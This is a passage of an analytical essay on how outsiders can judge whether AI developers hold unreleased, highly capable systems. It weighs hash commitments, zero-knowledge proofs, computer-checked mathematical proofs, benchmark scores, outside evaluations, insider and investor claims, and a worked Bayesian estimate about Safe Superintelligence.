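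Publishing a commitment proves that the developer had the message by that date, but not that an AI produced it, since a person could have written it. The developer can also publish many commitments and open only the flattering ones. If it commits to ten different forecasts of a share price and reveals only the one that came true, it has proved nothing about its ability to forecast. Outsiders therefore need to know how many commitments it made and to ask about any it has never opened.

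A laboratory could also make its silence easier to interpret by publishing a hash of its latest internal test results every month, whether or not they were interesting. The public would learn nothing about the results from the hash at the time. But if the laboratory later claimed to have had AGI since March, it could release the March results, and anyone could check that they matched the hash published then.

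### Proving that a particular model gave the answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. He shows you the balls, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million tries. After twenty rounds your friend knows that you can distinguish the balls, but he doesn't know which one is red.

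The developer of an AI model keeps the weights secret but publishes a commitment to them. Outsiders then choose a question, and the developer runs the model on it and publishes the answer with a mathematical certificate showing that the committed weights produce that answer. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the weights.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of the work in running a model is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of two tables A and B, we can pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by that result, and see whether the final result equals C times r. If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion individual multiplications by the ordinary method, while the check takes 300 million. A wrong C will almost always fail the check. Zero-knowledge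 systems combine related random checks with cryptography that hides the tables.

Most of the computation goes into producing the certificate. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that generating one took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights reading about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model itself would need about a second or less to read them on the same kind of chip. The certificate was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took seconds.

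We can use this to make a rough estimate for a serious piece of research. Suppose a model produced ten million tokens while solving a mathematical problem. If computing time grows in proportion, one chip would take about 52 days to produce the certificate. For a model a hundred times as large, it would take one chip 14 years, or a thousand chips five days. The true figures would probably be higher, because each new token takes more work as the text gets longer. That is far too much computation for everyday use, but a frontier developer could perhaps afford it for one famous result.

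Even with a perfect certificate, the developer could cheat by putting a human-written solution in the question or by training the model on the solution beforehand. Outsiders can rule out both by choosing a new problem after the developer has committed to the weights, as Fior chose the problems for Tartaglia.

### Four mathematical results from 2026

In practice, developers have used a simpler method, by publishing something that nobody else knew how to produce. Mathematics suits this well because a computer can check a proof that no person has read. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, authors write each step precisely enough for a small program to test it against the rules of logic. The reader still has to make sure that the theorem is stated correctly.

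On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

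1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement, not a similar one.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

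The volunteers couldn't have tailored these standards to the result, because the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the four questions behind them eight days earlier (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Torres also describes a 940-page proof attempt that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months when another mathematician made it public on the same day as Alpöge's. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's attempt.

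Anthropic didn't release the model, which Mills describes as a "research" version of Claude. Alpöge didn't publish a readable proof either, because Claude's attempts to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He dated the result to November 16, so he had waited four days to announce it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that he had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about making the result public, and that his announcement came soon after the company's record-breaking sale of shares. Anthropic itself had announced nothing when Quanta published its first report, so someone who followed only the company's own news would have missed the strongest evidence of what its models could do.

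OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, in a release covering 372 problems. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, so computers could check it before people had understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, but recognised a completely new construction in it.

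OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company was still working on releasing the model that produced them. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The secret had also partly leaked by then. OpenAI's file name dates the Unique Games paper to September 23, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own result because they had heard rumours of an AI proof.

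On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a famous prize problem. Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. OpenAI gave them the proof but not the model that found it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. Proof-checking software could not have found this fault because it checks logic, not who had an idea first.

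Anthropic published the shortest of the four proofs on December 2. It settles the invariant subspace problem by showing that not every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal model found a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. Anthropic released the five-page paper, signed by Claude, but not the model.

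All four proofs are correct, but some are stronger evidence than others that an AI wrote them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that Alpöge's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, so a hidden team of mathematicians could not plausibly have typed them. OpenAI's October release covered most areas of mathematics, which would also be very hard to fake with human experts. A person could have written the five-page argument on invariant subspaces, so outsiders who believe that Claude found it are relying mostly on Anthropic's word and record.

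### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof shows that somebody found an answer at least once. To judge how capable the system is, outsiders also need to know how often it fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model behind the October release about 4,000 open problems. The model obtained results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Without the number of attempts, a reader of the 372 results couldn't tell whether 9% or 45% was nearer the true rate.

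The results weren't all equally well checked. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. In notes quoted by the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had warned that some results without Lean versions "could have issues".

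Lean checks only what is in the Lean file. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof. A developer could in principle publish a correct formal proof next to a flawed explanation, and the formal proof would make the explanation look sound too.

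The cost of each result also depends on the failed attempts. OpenAI put the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million on 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each result. Some results took much more effort than the average. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for one of the most important results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours.

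How much people helped is harder to measure. Most of the October results came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine, while Alpöge worked with Claude through many rounds. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces extracts in which Alpöge takes credit for the direction. He says he had the idea of combining two lines of thought from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "began to leave me in awe". His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI published a related result, to November 16. We can't tell from the finished proof whether Claude would have found it with a less gifted partner. A company that wanted to replace its mathematicians would need to know this, and so would anyone asking whether the model is close to AGI.

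In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his colleagues there had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

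Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) in The New York Times. Both sides could be right about the facts they knew directly. If the Copenhagen group had published a hash of its findings before using Claude, it could prove it had them first. But the hash wouldn't show whether Anthropic's agents had found the system independently. To check that, outsiders would need the agents' instructions and a record of every time a person intervened.

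The enzymes are also a weaker demonstration than a theorem. As of early October, nobody knew what they did, and biologists need laboratory experiments to find out, which a day of computing can't replace.

Finally, a mathematical proof is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. Williams suggests that an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom both Williams and Mowshowitz quote, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can reliably test, including improvements to AI itself. If he is right, the proof is an important warning, though not evidence of skill at everything.

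AI does best on easily checked tasks, which also make the most convincing demonstrations. The best evidence therefore comes from the areas where AI is likely to be furthest ahead of its general ability, and this bias is hard to avoid. AGI would also need to be good at management, teaching and persuading a reluctant client, and no proof checker can verify those skills.

As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a laboratory has AGI. Suppose also that it would have an 80% chance of producing a landmark proof with AGI, and a 40% chance with a strong mathematical AI but no AGI. The proof then raises the probability of AGI to only about 18%, even though it makes the mathematical ability almost certain.

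### Test scores and outside evaluators

Developers can demonstrate broader abilities by reporting scores on standard tests, which is mostly how Anthropic disclosed what Model 2 could do. Scores reveal less than a released model does. But the developer chooses which version to test, how much computing power to use and which scores to publish, so outsiders must take more on trust.

OpenAI's o3 shows how two apparently honest scores can differ. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. It emerged soon afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions.

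OpenAI released o3 four months later, and it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software for its test, and Epoch AI used a newer version of FrontierMath. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI need not have acted in bad faith, but a reader who took 25% as a measure of the product would have greatly overestimated it.

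OpenAI could have settled part of this by publishing a commitment in December, such as a hash of the tested model's weights. An auditor could then have checked whether the model released in April had the same weights. The auditor would still have needed to know how much computing power each test used. Epoch AI could have reduced the other worry by testing o3 on new problems that OpenAI had never seen.

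Outside evaluators can also test a model before its release. METR (2026) lists such a test of GPT-5.6 Sol among its recent work. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This is an improvement if the evaluator is competent, can choose its own questions and is free to publish unfavorable results. But an evaluator can test only the model it receives, and it may not be able to tell which model is answering if the developer runs it on a private server, as happened with Reflection 70B.

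### Proving that a capability is absent

A developer sometimes wants to prove that its model can't do something dangerous. This is harder than proving that it can, because a single success proves a capability, while a failure may mean only that nobody asked in the right way. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing a task on each attempt. The chance that it fails every time is about 37% over 100 attempts, and a tester would need about 300 attempts to bring it below 5%. With better instructions or a skilled partner, the same model might succeed much more often.

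In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros are where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported the same failure. Just over three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis that used a different approach.

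Forecasters were also surprised. Williams notes that a group of forecasters with excellent records had given a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz writes that when someone asked Claude for the chance of such a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. Its biggest mistake, on later reflection, was to ignore the possibility that the person was asking because the proof already existed.

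In February, Anthropic tried to show that a model lacked a more important capability. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research and development in key fields, and rated the resulting risk as very low. The model had already scored about as high as possible on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

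METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the evidence in that section inadequate. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

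The survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to help rule the capability in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It contacted the five people who initially gave an answer other than "unlikely" to clarify their responses, but didn't do the same with those whose answers implied low risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it saw only summaries.

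One of the five participants never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) criticised the company in the original version of its review for counting a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the criticism from the updated version.

METR also doubted the survey because of its own 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People can overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on their own work. METR added that an AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

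METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though its conclusion did not extend to Mythos Preview. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. This inference from silence is reasonable because many people were in a position to notice, but it requires a released model. When a developer makes the same argument about a system that only its staff can use, outsiders lack the evidence that METR found most convincing.

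Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review, a right METR wants to remove in future. Normally this would make published reviews much less informative, since a company could suppress the bad ones. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so if the review had never appeared, people would have had good reason to suspect it was unfavourable. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove any text.

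### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in how much they require outsiders to take on trust:

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest on problems that others choose | The developer can solve that kind of problem | The answers, and that a method exists | Whether people helped, and whether the skill extends to other problems |
| Published hash | The developer had a message by a certain date | Nothing until the developer opens it | Who or what produced the message, whether it is true, and how many other commitments remain unopened |
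| Zero-knowledge proof | Fixed weights produced an answer to a given question | The answer, and the question if the developer publishes it | Whether the developer had trained the model on the answer |
| Computer-checked proof of an open problem | The theorem is true and somebody has found a proof | The proof, though perhaps not in readable form | Failed attempts, human help, cost and general ability |
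| Scientific discovery | The finding is real, once others have confirmed it | The finding and some of the methods | Who found it first, and how much people guided the search |
| The developer's own test score | Little, unless outsiders trust the developer | A number and perhaps the test conditions | Which version it tested, how much computing it used, and whether the answers had leaked |
| Test by an outside evaluator | The model that the evaluator received can do the tasks | The model's answers, to the evaluator | Whether the developer has a better model, and whether the evaluator can publish freely |
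| Staff survey to show that a capability is absent | What staff said they believed | A summary of their answers | Whether they were right, and what the model could do with better tools |

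## What insiders and investors add, and the case of Safe Superintelligence

Outsiders often have no proof or test scores, only the claims of people who work at a laboratory or have invested in it. How credible those claims are depends largely on what the speaker would lose by being wrong.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Suppose every AI company gains if investors think it has AGI, and loses nothing by falsely claiming to have it. Companies with AGI and companies without it will then make the same claim, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and listeners learn nothing from the claim.

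Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. For example, an engineer who warns a colleague that a new model keeps deleting files has no reason to mislead. The more their interests differ, the vaguer a message has to be for the listener to rely on it. The interests of a chief executive who is raising money differ from the listener's almost enough that the listener should ignore the message.

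A *costly signal* is an act that would be too difficult or expensive for someone who lacked what it signals. In Michael Spence's example from 1973, a degree can impress employers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to earn. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, but a company with a disappointing model would have given up less by doing the same, so withholding a model is a poor signal of its strength.

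Turning down a takeover is a better signal. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and SSI refused, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts about AI. Suppose a founder could sell their shares for $5 billion in such a takeover, or keep shares that will be worth $20 billion if the research succeeds and $1 billion if it fails. The founder should sell if they know the research has failed and refuse if they know it has succeeded. But they should also refuse if they think it has more than a 21% chance of success, so a refusal shows the founder's confidence in the research, which may be mistaken.

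A statement to financial regulators falls between talk and a costly signal. Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to warn that it "may imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called this a highly scary sentence to find in an S-1. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so lawyers check it carefully. But a company gets into more trouble for leaving out a risk than for mentioning one that never happens, so it has reason to include every warning it can. The sentence is decent evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but weak evidence of how close it was.

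### Executives who say AGI has arrived

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In 2026 several executives went further:

| Speaker | Claim | Definition | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, to Forbes in February | OpenAI had basically built AGI, or was very close | None given | OpenAI was raising money |
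| Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, on Lex Fridman's podcast in March | AGI had been achieved | Fridman's: an AI that could start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion | Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers buy |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI, to reporters in September | He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI | He left it to users to decide whether the new model qualified | OpenAI was launching that model |

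Altman took his claim back within days, explaining that he had meant it in a "spiritual" sense and that AGI still needed a number of medium-sized breakthroughs. He seems to have faced no consequences for either the claim or the retraction, which is why claims like this carry little weight.

Huang's claim was weaker than it sounds. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and imagined an AI making an app that was briefly very popular. He put the chance of 100,000 such AIs building a company like Nvidia at zero. By the broader definition of AGI used here, he was saying that AGI had not arrived.

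Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said at the model's briefing that he thought AGI "might be about this model". Customers would be able to try Astra within days and judge the claim for themselves, which they cannot do when a system is hidden. Willison (2026) quotes an early result from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on whose general index Astra scored 61 points. That was the same score as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better on coding, where it matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

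That index has no threshold score for AGI, so the result doesn't prove Brockman wrong. But if Astra's general ability makes it AGI, then at least two other models on sale that week could be called AGI with equal justification, and one of them was a competitor's.

OpenAI had revealed Astra in a much more informative way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* describes a blog post about ten results in mathematics and computer science, whose third paragraph credited them to an internal version of the model. Mathematicians could check those results, so a careful reader would have learned more about what OpenAI had, even though the post didn't mention an AGI era.

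An executive's announcement that AGI has arrived should therefore barely change anyone's estimate. It would deserve more weight if it went against the speaker's interests, for example if a company that feared regulation admitted under oath that it had AGI.

### Whistleblowers and anonymous sources

An employee who reveals a secret system may lose a job, friends and a great deal of money, and few people would risk that much for a warning they didn't believe. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

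But a sincere witness can be mistaken. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him after he went public. Hardly any experts agreed with him. His willingness to sacrifice his job was evidence that he believed the claim, but it wasn't evidence that the chatbot was sentient.

If a worker at a large AI company announced that the company had a secret AGI, most people would probably dismiss the claim as hype. Employees often own shares, and a warning that a model is frighteningly powerful also advertises it. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because of possible misuse, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Someone who expects an AGI to stay secret can therefore argue that even a leak wouldn't reveal it, because nobody would believe the leaker.

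Outsiders should also give a bare warning much less weight when it comes from a large company than from a small one, because a large company has more employees who might raise a false alarm. Suppose each employee has a one in 5,000 chance per year of wrongly claiming that the company has AGI. With 5,000 employees, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 63%. Even if a real AGI made a warning 95% likely, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. With fifty employees, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If a real AGI made a warning 30% likely, the ratio would be 30.

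One reply to the argument about hype is that a leaker can bring evidence. Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal Facebook research before she left the company in 2021. Facebook disputed what the documents meant, but it couldn't plausibly deny that they existed. Documents about a secret AGI might include test results, security plans or instructions to staff. Such documents are easy to forge with AI, so the most useful ones would contain details that outsiders can check elsewhere, such as a large equipment order or the date of a future announcement.

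A model's outputs can be even better evidence, depending on what they are. Lemoine published his conversations with LaMDA, but a chatbot trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. A solution to a famous open problem would be much harder to explain away. The leaker would still have to show that the company's model produced it, perhaps by having the model answer new questions chosen by a journalist.

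Newspapers rely more often on anonymous sources, who are harder to judge because readers can't see what they risk or how they know. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had sent the board a letter warning about a discovery called Q*, which some at the company thought might lead to AGI. The model could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had two unnamed sources and hadn't seen the letter, and a source told another outlet that the board never received one.

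Q* was real, and OpenAI developed it into its first reasoning model, o1, released ten months later. People who dismissed the story as gossip missed one of the most important advances of those years, but those who concluded that OpenAI had AGI were badly wrong. Insiders can easily know that something has happened, and the sources seem to have been right about that. They seem to have been much less reliable on how much it mattered, because nobody knew that yet.

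### When several sources count as one

If sources are independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose a claim has a 1% prior and each source has a likelihood ratio of 5. One source raises the probability to about 5%, and three independent ones raise it to 56%. If all three heard the claim from the same colleague, they provide no more evidence than one source, and the probability stays at about 5%.

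Sources are independent in this sense if, were the claim false, one source being wrong would not make the others more likely to be wrong. Two engineers who ran separate tests of a model meet this standard fairly well. Two engineers who read the same slide about one test don't, even if they have never met, and neither do two investors who own shares and heard the founder's presentation.

Sources can be independent of one another on one question but not on another. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios in November 2026 about far more powerful models inside Anthropic and OpenAI. That many sources are enough to establish that staff were arguing about whether to release future models, since each could have heard the arguments personally. But their view of how strong the models were may have come from a few internal evaluations that most of them had only read about.

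Social media can make one rumour look like many. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, theorised in August that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. News accounts soon repeated this with rows of siren emojis, so a reader could see the theory many times even though it came from one person. Other posters tried to work out Astra's release date from an OpenAI employee's remark about a different product, and some used numerology.

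### What Safe Superintelligence made public

SSI lets outsiders weigh all these kinds of evidence together, because it has published almost nothing else. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI much more capable than people. According to the Associated Press, the founders vowed in their announcement that "product cycles" wouldn't distract them.

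SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, $2 billion the following spring at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Published totals conflict, but these three widely reported rounds add up to $8 billion. SSI's *Updates* (2025) lists NFDG, a fund that Gross helped run, among the company's first backers. FutureSearch found one web page that listed SSI's revenue as $1.2 million, although SSI has never sold anything.

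The $32 billion valuation reveals little about the research. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed a valuation of about that size to SSI's outstanding reputation. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, and later the GPT models. Investors could have paid the same price for his record alone. They also didn't need to think success was likely. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, a 3.2% chance of success would justify $32 billion.

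Gross left on June 29, 2025, and joined Meta's new AI laboratory. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." Gross's departure is only mild evidence against a breakthrough. A founder who had just seen one would have had a strong reason to stay, but Meta was offering recruits enormous sums that summer, and Gross was better known as an investor than as a researcher.

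The company is also very small. Globes put its staff at over fifty in August 2026, while 智东西 counted 33 on LinkedIn a month earlier. At a leak rate of 0.1% per person per month, fifty people would have a 55% chance of keeping a secret for a year. The shortage of leaks from SSI is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to leak.

### The November 2025 interview

Sutskever talked at length about his ideas on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. According to 机器之心's summary, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved AI mostly by using more data and computing power. He thought the large gains from scaling were running out and that research mattered again. His main complaint was that current models generalise far worse than people. They may excel at a test and then fail at a slightly different task.

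When Patel asked what was missing, Sutskever said he had views but couldn't discuss them freely. A researcher with either a valuable secret or an untested hunch would answer like that.

His forecast is more useful. He thought it would take five to twenty years to build a system that could learn as well as a person. That is an odd thing to tell the public when your investors are waiting for results, although the head of a company that already had AGI could have said it to hide the fact. Unlike Huang's and Brockman's claims, his forecast went against his financial interest.

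He also softened SSI's plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He said that even if the company went straight for superintelligence, it would release the system gradually, and that he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI. This makes the plan a slightly weaker explanation for SSI's later silence. FutureSearch dates the interview to July 2026, which makes his change of mind look more recent than it was.

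### What Nvidia saw

On July 27, 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership. SSI said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI after getting what the two companies called "rare access" to its research. This is the best public evidence that SSI's research has substance, because the investment is large and Nvidia employs many AI researchers who could recognise an empty presentation. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia also credited SSI with several significant milestones. The joint announcement was more cautious and described a new research direction that SSI had been "quietly advancing".

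We don't know what the access involved. Nvidia's researchers might have spent weeks testing a model on problems of their own, or its executives might have watched a presentation. Companies sometimes invest after a poor inspection because they are afraid of losing a deal. In the early 2010s the pharmacy chain Walgreens went into business with the blood-testing company Theranos, even though Theranos had refused to let Walgreens' own expert inspect its laboratory. Walgreens was worried that its rival CVS would make a deal with Theranos first. Theranos's machines didn't work as advertised.

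Nvidia also had reasons to invest that had little to do with a breakthrough. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, points out that SSI had mainly used Google's chips, so the deal took a prestigious customer from a competitor. Nvidia had made a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines, another start-up whose founder came from OpenAI. Globes expected SSI to return much of the money by buying Nvidia's processors. If SSI spent $4 billion of the $5 billion on hardware that cost Nvidia $1 billion to make, Nvidia would get $3 billion back as profit, reducing the net cost of its stake to $2 billion.

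We could infer more from the price, but neither company disclosed it. At the old valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion would buy about 16% of SSI. If Nvidia accepted 5% for the same money, it valued the company at $100 billion and had probably seen something that impressed it.

### The rumours of August 2026

Around the start of August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wrote that he had just gotten access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the developer. Many people assumed he meant SSI because a16z had backed it, but the firm had backed plenty of other AI companies too.

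The same day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on a rumour, which he said he couldn't verify, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends by changing its weights as it reads. A day later Globes, citing unnamed experts, described continual learning as SSI's apparent solution. It also quoted a researcher at the University of Toronto who had tried a model from an unnamed company and found that it could draw on everything he had written in the past 15 years. A model with a good search engine might have given the same impression.

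Of the four or five apparent sources for these reports, only Baker had named SSI and a date. Casado and the Toronto researcher hadn't identified the company, Curran had only a rumour, and the experts may have been repeating it. Baker and Casado also had money in SSI, and their firms would benefit from excitement about it. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, those investors either hadn't seen a breakthrough in private or had seen one and didn't think it was enough.

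SSI released no model in August, and no release followed more rumours in October. By November 26 it had still released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch. In August, FutureSearch had given a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce something before the end of 2026. It put the chance at 5% in a separate forecast (2026) in mid-November, then lowered its August forecast to 3% late that month. It now thinks the most likely outcome, at 40%, is that SSI shows nothing before 2029.

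Part of the drop from 38% to 3% reflects the shorter time left in the year. The failed rumour is better evidence about Baker than about SSI's research. He may have accurately repeated a plan that slipped, as AI companies' plans often do.

### Adding up the evidence on SSI

We can now give each item a rough likelihood ratio. Here a *breakthrough* means a method that works clearly better than those the frontier developers use, whether or not SSI has trained a large model with it. The percentages are judgements, and other people would choose different ones:

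| Evidence | Chance if SSI has a breakthrough | Chance if it hasn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years without publications, under a policy announced at the start | 98% | 100% | 0.98 |
| A $32 billion valuation | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Refusing Meta's offer | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Gross's departure | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Nvidia's investment after private inspection | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Enthusiastic hints from backers | 44% | 40% | 1.1 |
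| No model by late November, after those hints | 75% | 90% | 0.83 |

The ratios multiply to about 2.7, which raises a 10% prior to 23%. Without Nvidia's investment, the other items almost cancel out, and the estimate would be 11%. Someone who started at 30% because they thought very highly of Sutskever would end at 54%, so the starting point matters more than anything SSI has done in public.

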